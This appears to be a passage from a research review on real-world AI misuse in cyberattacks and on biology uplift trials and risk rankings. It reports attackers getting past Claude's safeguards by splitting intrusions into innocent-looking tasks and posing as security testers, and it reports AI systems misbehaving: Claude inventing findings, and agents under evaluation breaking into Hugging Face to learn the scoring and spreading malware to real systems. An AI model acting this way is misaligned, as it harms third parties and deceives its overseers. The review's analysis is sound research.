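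Microsoft named no victims and had found no significant attacks that used the models it was watching. Campus Technology's *Microsoft, OpenAI Shut Down State-Sponsored Hackers Using OpenAI LLMs* (2024) quotes OpenAI's similar summary that the groups used its models to look up public information, translate text, find errors in code and run "basic coding tasks". Microsoft recognised the hackers from their infrastructure, and OpenAI could check what they had done with its models.

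By August 2025, criminals were using AI in the attack itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reports a large extortion operation in which the attacker used Claude Code, a North Korean scheme to get jobs fraudulently, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had written. By Anthropic's own account, the attacker in the extortion case got into networks through compromised VPNs, the private connections that employees use to work remotely. People still directed that operation closely.

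The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) states that over the previous year attackers had gone beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while running. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers still using AI to work more productively when researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware.

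### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) claims that AI did 80–90% of the intrusion work. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

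The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Copies of Claude then searched for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data they found. The attacks relied mostly on free tools that security professionals also use.

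People chose the targets and decided when to go from scanning a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to reach further machines, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic gives timings for two examples. In the first, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In the second, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. People therefore contributed between 1% and 14% of the total working time in these examples. In the database example, the person gave approval only at the end, after Claude had created a hidden account and downloaded the results.

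Anthropic inferred the 80–90% figure from the number and speed of the requests and from patterns of activity. The figure covers "tactical" work, but Anthropic did not explain how it counted this work or whether the count included building the framework. The figure also doesn't measure how important each task was, and ten minutes spent choosing a victim may affect the outcome more than four hours of scanning.

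Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic wrote that the attackers had to check every result carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting a few minutes. Perhaps the timings leave out some of the checking, or other copies of the model did the checking.

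The main complaint is that outsiders have almost no evidence to examine. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a hostile post on a company blog, points out that Anthropic published no file fingerprints, domain names, IP addresses or logs. Security firms usually publish such details so that other organisations can search their own systems for the same attacker. The post is a weak source, but Anthropic's full text does lack these details. Anthropic notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations but named none of them. Outsiders therefore cannot check the link to China, the number of victims or the share of the work that AI did.

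Because of this gap, the most quoted number about AI in real attacks remains one company's estimate, though the gap does not mean that the campaign was invented. The International AI Safety Report repeated the number and attributed it to the developer, so the report does not independently confirm it. Anthropic does not seem to have released the missing data in response to the criticism, although it published technical details of this kind for several cases in 2026.

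### The cases of 2026

In the May 2026 edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals were planning to use it against many organisations at once, according to the report. The exploit bypassed the second login check (two-factor authentication) in a popular tool for managing computer systems, but an attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. The flaw was a logic error, which traditional scanners often miss.

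Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. It did not have the attackers' conversations with a model, and it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thought this might have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered the attack. SiliconANGLE calls it the first confirmed case, but Google claimed only high confidence. Neither source names any victims.

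Google also described AI-assisted malware that suspected Russian attackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. One program, LONGSTREAM, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, which serves only to make the program look harmless. Another program, PROMPTSPY, attacks Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and receives instructions on where to tap or swipe. The security company ESET had identified PROMPTSPY before Google analysed it. However, Google wrote that attackers still used language models most often for research and troubleshooting.

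Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the best-documented harm. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Attacker | What the attacker did | The part AI played |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Aimed at more than 20 organisations, copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government body | Set up phishing sites, ran commands inside networks and rewrote malware when security products detected it |
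| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of a software company | Searched for passwords and extracted data, with agents doing nearly all the work in one series of thefts |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Aimed at about 50 organisations and took student data from an education company | Searched security products for flaws around the clock |
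| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Took about 26 gigabytes from one victim, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days | Tested and attacked websites without supervision |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking political activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 political parties, media outlets and other targets | Helped develop an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw and build a search site for stolen personal data |

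The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable, its most capable models. The damage in the table therefore came from models that Anthropic had not considered dangerous enough to restrict the way it restricted Mythos Preview.

These cases have somewhat better support than GTG-1002. Anthropic listed internet addresses and other technical traces for several of them. It also noted that Microsoft had published a report in July on one of the Russian group's methods, which redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malware. That supports the claim that the attack happened, but not Anthropic's account of what AI did. Only Anthropic could see the requests to Claude, and it did not name most victims.

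Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and warned that they were not typical. A broader sample covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of these accounts, or about 560, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught. It cannot show how many attackers use AI, or how many of the 560 went on to harm anyone.

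### Would the attacks have happened without AI?

An attack that used AI may not have depended on it. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 attacks in the year before they adopt AI and 1,000 in the year after, 600 of them with AI. The share of attacks that use AI has risen from zero to 60%, but AI has added no attacks. Now suppose there are 1,300 attacks in the second year and only 300 use AI, all by newcomers who could not have carried them out without it. The share is then 23%, but AI has added 300 attacks. AI could also make each attack more harmful without changing the number of attacks.

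Much of the evidence fits the first situation. Several of the attackers had long experience, including Salmon Typhoon, which had been operating for more than a decade when it began asking chatbots for translations, and ShinyHunters, which already had a record of large data thefts. Anthropic wrote that the attacks of 2026 relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. It also found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins, so the degree of automation is a poor measure of harm.

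The strongest reasons to think that AI added attacks or made them worse come from other cases, though they rest on Anthropic's judgement of what the attackers could have done without it. A ransomware seller with basic coding skills might have had nothing to sell without AI. The French-speaking activist got into 14 organisations working alone, and Anthropic thought that campaigns of this size would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Attacks also became faster, with one ShinyHunters affiliate going from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

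In its September report, Anthropic tried to measure uplift, but its case studies cover only attackers who used AI, because an AI company has no records of similar attackers who worked without AI.

Anthropic also gives an economic reason to expect more attacks: AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible profit about the same, so smaller targets become worth attacking. This is plausible, and it matches Meserole's concern about small operators of water systems and hospitals. But criminals still have to collect ransoms or sell what they steal, and Anthropic found that people kept control of that step. If that step takes as much work as before, extortion will increase less than the lower cost of break-ins would suggest.

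Government crime statistics and insurance claims can show whether attacks and losses are increasing, but a victim usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI. Google had to infer it from comments in the code, and Anthropic learned of it from its own customers' requests. Even a reliable count of claims involving AI would not show whether the attackers needed it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report could offer only a judgement that AI probably played a secondary part in the recent rise in ransomware.

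Insurers could provide better evidence than a simple count because they know how many organisations they cover and how large each one is. If claims from small organisations, but not large ones, rose sharply after a capable model became available, this would support the economic argument, although a change in ransom payments or in the insured organisations' defences could produce the same pattern. Anthropic's case studies contain no such data.

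The number of published cases is an even less reliable guide to the total. AI companies have built teams to look for misuse, so some of the increase since 2024 reflects more searching. Other cases remain hidden, such as those in which attackers run open-weight models privately. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Break-ins by AI agents under test

In 2026 there was also a series of intrusions that no human attacker had planned. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI later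 paused part of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

The Hugging Face break-in is better confirmed than most criminal cases, because the victim, the developer and an outside evaluator all reported it. It also clearly depended on AI, because no person was trying to break into the company. But it is evidence of cyber ability combined with a loss of human control, so a report may reasonably count it as a loss-of-control risk rather than as misuse. Anthropic counted incidents in cyber tests this way when it raised its rating for misaligned AI in August. Someone who reads only a report's sections on criminals and states could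 therefore underestimate the weight given to AI's cyber abilities in the report as a whole.

### The public record in biology

There seems to be no public, verified case of AI materially helping someone carry out or attempt a biological attack. The nearest evidence is a set of five cases in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. It wrote that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude.

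In the first case, Anthropic's classifier blocked requests in May 2026 for help with a grant application. The researchers wanted to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. They presented the work as civilian but planned to do it at a military institute. Their requests came through a platform that gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began using other companies' models for prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude later helped edit the research outputs.

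Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's safeguards kept this work on two of its weakest models, which the company estimated gave mainly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers did not block it because the project focused on weakening a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with stated medical purposes.

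In these cases, scientists with state or military connections sought AI for research that could also serve a weapons programme, and some hid who they were to get it. None of the cases shows an attempt to build a weapon. Using AI to draft a grant application in an hour saves a scientist a lot of writing, but the scientist still has to do the laboratory work. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

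Outsiders can check even less here than in the cyber cases. Anthropic withheld many of the technical details, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries partly to protect the scientists. Its own information was also incomplete, because the chikungunya platform used a service that kept no record of conversations. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

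Scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A company that reads such a scientist's requests might find no sign of a weapon because the scientist does not know of one. Governments may know more, but they often classify what they know.

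A biological attack could also go unrecognised, whereas a victim of data theft learns of the attack when the hackers demand money. Investigators might mistake a deliberate release of chikungunya, which circulates naturally, for an ordinary outbreak. They would then have no reason to look for the attackers or for any AI model they had used.

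## Trials of whether AI helps people with biological laboratory work

Researchers have no known attack to study, so they have used uplift trials to estimate how much AI would help someone trying to make a biological weapon. In the first trials, people wrote plans or answered questions. Later trials tested novices in a laboratory, and the measured benefit was much smaller and less certain.

### Plans on paper

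In January 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which small teams role-played planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable each plan was, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

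OpenAI published a trial with 100 people the same month. Half were biologists with doctorates and half were students who had taken some university biology. OpenAI asked everyone about the stages of making a biological threat, and gave some people in each half GPT-4, its best model at the time, as well as the internet. The people with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

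Anthropic reported a stronger result in 2025. Novices drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and the plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those written with the internet alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, list this result among the reasons for the model's ASL-3 safeguards. They also note that earlier uplift studies had involved as few as 8 to 10 people.

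The three results do not form a trend, because the tasks and grading differed. Writing plans is also the kind of task language models are best at. A grader who checks that a plan covers every stage will give a thorough plan a high score, even if its author could not carry out the first stage.

### Questions about laboratory work

Troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment failed, is closer to practical skill than planning is. The non-profit SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to test this skill, with 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. To get a question right, the person or model must pick out all the true statements, and no false ones, from a list of 4 to 10, so a random guess succeeds at most about once in 16 attempts.

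About three dozen expert virologists averaged 22% on the parts of the test they took. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI or their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, better than 94% of the experts. More recent models score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

These scores show what a model knows when an expert has written the question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a newer model's results on a revised version of the test. It cautions that the test does not measure success in a laboratory or how much a model improves a user's performance.

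Zhang and colleagues measured how much models improve novices' answers to biology tasks, working entirely on a computer. The novices worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background did the written questions, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47, who could program, did coding tasks and longer problems, usually one task each. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

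On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet alone and 28% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across all the tasks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), so it makes the gain look larger than a ratio of success rates would. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a large effect, though the written part of it depends on only ten people.

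The one exception was a long virology problem in which everyone received the scientific paper that contained the key method. Novices with AI scored 53%, slightly below the 58% of those without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI would otherwise have helped by finding the right source, which everyone already had. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

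The novices also failed to use the models' full ability. On a set of molecular biology questions that required no lab work, novices using AI scored 25%, while a model working alone scored 49%.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience in laboratory biology. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without it had succeeded.

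Ten people are too few to show much. If o1 made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to o1 would still occur about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped people who got stuck, which made o1's effect harder to isolate. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that such studies should focus on recording where and how people fail, because they usually wouldn't reach statistical significance.

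In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biological laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

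The five tasks represented stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus used does not cause disease. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure an amount of RNA. The main outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence. Staff gave safety training and explained the goals, but participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a longer list.

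The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in August, for the last few weeks of the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked requests could not explain a low success rate. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI.

Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group. One of the three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all three developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

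Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The numbers of people below are calculated from the percentages, differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Keeping cells alive | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
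| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The strongest result was for keeping cells alive, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded at this task with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

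The AI group also got further through the tasks they did not finish. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. The results for these steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that AI helped people get started, which a count of finished tasks would not show.

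Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the five tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which gives a range of plausible effects and the probability of each. They had not planned this analysis before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62). If 20% of novices succeeded with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI. The probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (interval, 0.69 to 2.35).

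The upper limit is coincidentally 2.62 in both the pooled analysis of all the tasks and the result from the nine people who completed the core sequence.

### What the null result rules out

A trial can miss a real effect if too few people take part or too few succeed. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated completion rates, predicting 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder for novices than expected, which made the trial less able to detect a difference.

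A standard formula gives the difference that such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting:

p₂ − p₁ ≈ 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Here p₁ is the success rate with the internet alone, p₂ is the rate with AI and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ at 0.066 and n at about 76.5, the two sides match when p₂ is about 0.22:

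0.22 − 0.066 = 0.154, and 2.8 × √[(0.062 + 0.172) / 76.5] = 0.155

AI would therefore have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% (5 people) to about 22% (about 17 people) for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit, so the required rate was slightly lower, at roughly 20%. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. According to the formula, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold increase in the success rate.

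These figures describe the trial's sensitivity, not its result. Whether the result is evidence against a given effect of AI depends on how often 77 people with AI would produce four successes or fewer if AI had that effect and the true success rate with the internet alone were 6.6%.

| True effect of AI on the success rate | Success rate with AI | Chance of four or fewer successes |
|---|---|---|
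| None | 6.6% | 42% |
| 1.5-fold | 9.9% | 11% |
| 2-fold | 13.2% | 2% |
| 3-fold | 19.7% | 0.03% |

The result, with four people finishing, is strong evidence against AI having tripled success but only weak evidence against a 1.5-fold gain. If AI had tripled success, about 15 people would have been expected to finish, and four or fewer would be very unlikely. With a 1.5-fold gain, between seven and eight would have been expected, and four or fewer would happen about once in nine trials.

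The evidence against the larger effects is weaker than it appears in the table, because the 6.6% is based on only five successes. The true rate might be 4%. A tripling would then raise it to 12%, and four or fewer successes would occur about 4% of the time. Hong and colleagues' published interval for the core sequence, which allows for chance in both groups, narrowly excludes a tripling but does not exclude a doubling.

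Later papers have drawn similar conclusions. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how well models refuse dangerous biological requests, notes that frequent failure in both groups reduced the trial's statistical power. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that AI may help much more with computer analysis than with physical work.

### Physical skill or bad advice?

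The results of the two large trials seem at first to conflict, though both used models from around the middle of 2025, including several of the same ones. Novices with these models beat virologists on a written test in one trial, but in the other, which took place in a laboratory, they completed the core sequence no more often than people with only the internet.

One reason is that the experts who write test questions have already decided which details matter, while a novice in a laboratory has to work this out. If a cell culture is dying, the novice has to notice, describe the problem accurately, judge whether the model's reply makes sense and carry out the advice by hand. Mistakes also accumulate. If someone gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time and cannot repair an error, only about 12% of attempts will succeed.

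Many biologists would say that what is missing is tacit knowledge, the skill people learn through practice and struggle to put into words. Several findings support them. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how a technique should look. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Trained scientists seem to face the same limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

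The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Keeping cells alive depends on careful handling and a trained eye, so it should have been one of the hardest tasks to learn from text. But more than half of the internet group managed it, and AI had its clearest effect on this task. Assembling DNA also takes practical skill, but a novice must first choose the right pieces and materials, which takes knowledge. The AI group did slightly worse than the internet group on that task. They requested their first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

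The models often gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reached the same conclusion after SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. In its example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The transcripts are direct evidence of what the models told people, although SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test and so has some stake in showing that a model's knowledge matters.

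If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial may be weak evidence about current models. Even with the correct list of materials, though, a novice could still fail at the next step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice, but nobody has yet shown that novices who follow it succeed more often. Tests have also moved closer to ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published the same day, tests how agents interpret raw data from 100 routine tasks, so it too measures the model's ability rather than the user's.

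Another possibility is that people used the models poorly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show what has gone wrong. But people who used AI more were not clearly better at keeping cells alive. Heavier use was estimated to raise the odds of success by 39%, but the interval ran from a 29% reduction to a 173% increase, which is too wide to show whether practice with AI would help.

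Bad advice probably explains much of the failure at assembling DNA, and physical skill probably matters more in tasks that require careful handling. A future trial could separate the two causes by adding a third group of novices, whose questions a human expert answers in writing. If this group also failed, the barrier would be physical skill. If it succeeded, better models would probably help too.

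No laboratory trial with models released in 2026 seems to have appeared by November 2026. The evidence on laboratory work in September's review of AI and biosecurity still came from the trial of mid-2025 models. Such trials are slow, and Hong and colleagues, who finished theirs in August 2025, published it in February 2026.

### Why "inconclusive" does not mean safe

Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there is none. To show that AI adds little, researchers would have to set a limit on the acceptable gain beforehand, then find that the whole interval lies below it. The laboratory trial would fail this test if the limit were a 1.5-fold gain, because its intervals extend to 2.62, but it would pass if the limit were threefold. Researchers cannot derive the limit from statistics, because it depends on how much harm an additional success could do; a 1.5-fold gain might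 be acceptable in a school chemistry course but not in the production of a dangerous virus.

Bengio and colleagues note that the same uncertainty led several companies to add safeguards in 2025. The laboratory trial does not rule out meaningful help to novices either, so it gives those companies no strong reason to remove the safeguards. But it does not show that the danger was real, and it weakens the most alarming interpretations of the written tests, at least for the models of that time.

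The trial's results could also overstate or understate how much AI would help a real attacker. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. An attacker without those advantages might fail long before a model's advice mattered. But a determined attacker might have more than eight weeks, better models or some training in biology. The trial included only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

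The models in the laboratory trial had no safety classifiers, but ordinary users would not necessarily get less help from models that have them. In the written trial by Zhang and colleagues, where companies' safeguards did apply, about 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. Those participants were working on test questions, not weapons, and some had experience in testing models. Still, their success shows that the safeguards of mid-2025 did not reliably stop novices from getting answers on sensitive biology.

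## How evidence moves a ranking of risks

The laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI, but companies did not lower their biological risk ratings after it was published in February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its cyber abilities, before anyone had reported an attack that used the model. So the evidence closest to actual harm does not always change a risk's weight the most. The effect of evidence depends on which indicator of weight one uses, and on whether people rank risks by likelihood or by expected harm.

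### What changed, and after which evidence

| Date | Sign that changed | Evidence at the time | What the dates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | Action: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add safeguards for biology | The companies' own tests, and no known attack | An attack cannot be the cause |
| October 2025 | Length: cyber nearly equals biology in the First Key Update | Reports of criminals using AI, and better test scores | The GTG-1002 report came later |
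| February 2026 | Wording: "strong evidence" that attackers use AI | Company reports of attacks in 2025 | Incidents probably contributed |
| February 2026 | Tracking: OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex High in cyber | OpenAI's assessment of the model, and the GTG-1002 report | Either may have contributed |
| April 2026 | Action: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Flaws and exploits the model produced in tests | No known attack with this model came first |
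| September 2026 | Tracking and action: OpenAI rates Astra Critical in cyber | OpenAI's assessment of the model, and the Hugging Face break-in | Either may have contributed |

Reports mostly changed their wording on cyberattacks after incidents, while companies mostly acted after tests. This is partly because a review of research can describe an attack only after someone has reported it, but a developer has to choose safeguards before outsiders can misuse the model.

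Dates can rule out a cause more easily than they can establish one. The October update gave cyber almost as much space as biology a month before Anthropic reported the spying campaign GTG-1002, so Anthropic's report cannot have caused the change. OpenAI rated Astra Critical seven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in, the company's tests or both could have led to the rating, and the dates are consistent with all three.

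The International AI Safety Report cited companies' new biological safeguards, which were a response to the companies' own tests. A reader who treats the tests, the safeguards and the report as three separate warnings is counting much of the same evidence three times. The three companies also acted within about three months of one another. They may have copied each other, or their models may have reached similar abilities at about the same time.

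Other changes fit neither pattern. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known biological weapons because of the gap in its filters, not because its models had become more capable. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 June. This was strong action, but the order covered whole models, so it does not show which of their abilities worried the government.

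### Likelihood and expected harm

A report can rank risks by likelihood or by expected harm, which is an event's probability multiplied by its severity, the harm it would do if it happened. The same evidence can change one ranking without changing the other.

Suppose a serious cyberattack has a 20% chance of happening each year and would do 1 unit of harm, while a biological attack has a 0.1% chance and would do 10,000 units. The cyberattack is 200 times as likely, but its expected harm is only 0.2 units a year (0.2 × 1), compared with 10 for the biological attack (0.001 × 10,000). Now suppose a year of break-ins convinces everyone that the chance of a cyberattack is 90%. Its expected harm rises to 0.9 units. The biological attack's expected harm is still about 11 times as large, and would be 10 times as large even if a cyberattack were certain.

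In this example, weak evidence about biological attacks could matter more than strong evidence about cyberattacks. Raising the chance of a biological attack from 0.1% to 0.2% would add 10 units of expected harm, although a cyberattack would still be far more likely.

All this depends on the figure of 10,000, which is an assumption.

| Harm from a biological attack, if a cyberattack does 1 unit | Expected harm from biology | Leader when cyber is at 20% | Leader when cyber is at 90% |
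|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Biology | Biology |
| 500 | 0.5 | Biology | Cyber |
| 100 | 0.1 | Cyber | Cyber |

The new evidence about cyberattacks reverses the ranking of the two risks only if a biological attack would do between 200 and 900 times as much harm as a cyberattack. Nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic and measured its severity, so people who agree about every test and incident can still disagree about which risk is greater.

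A single figure for cyber also leaves out the rare, very bad cases. A separate 1% chance each year of a cyberattack that did 2,000 units of harm would add 20 units of expected harm and put cyber ahead, so a ranking by expected harm does not automatically favour biology.

### Estimates with real numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide the calculation into more steps. For each kind of attack, they estimate:

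expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. This matters most for cyberattacks, because there was already a great deal of cybercrime. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cyber damage, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence, so they treat it only as a rough guide to scale. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, about a thirtieth of the estimate.

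For biology, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives one for a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have relevant training, how many of them could make the virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

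Righetti then supposed that AI enabled an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. The number of people able to engineer such viruses would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise proportionally less, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because he assumes that most of the additional people are less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. That would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion.

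Righetti's estimate of total expected deaths with AI is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his model and gave a median of 8,000 deaths, compared with his 14,000.

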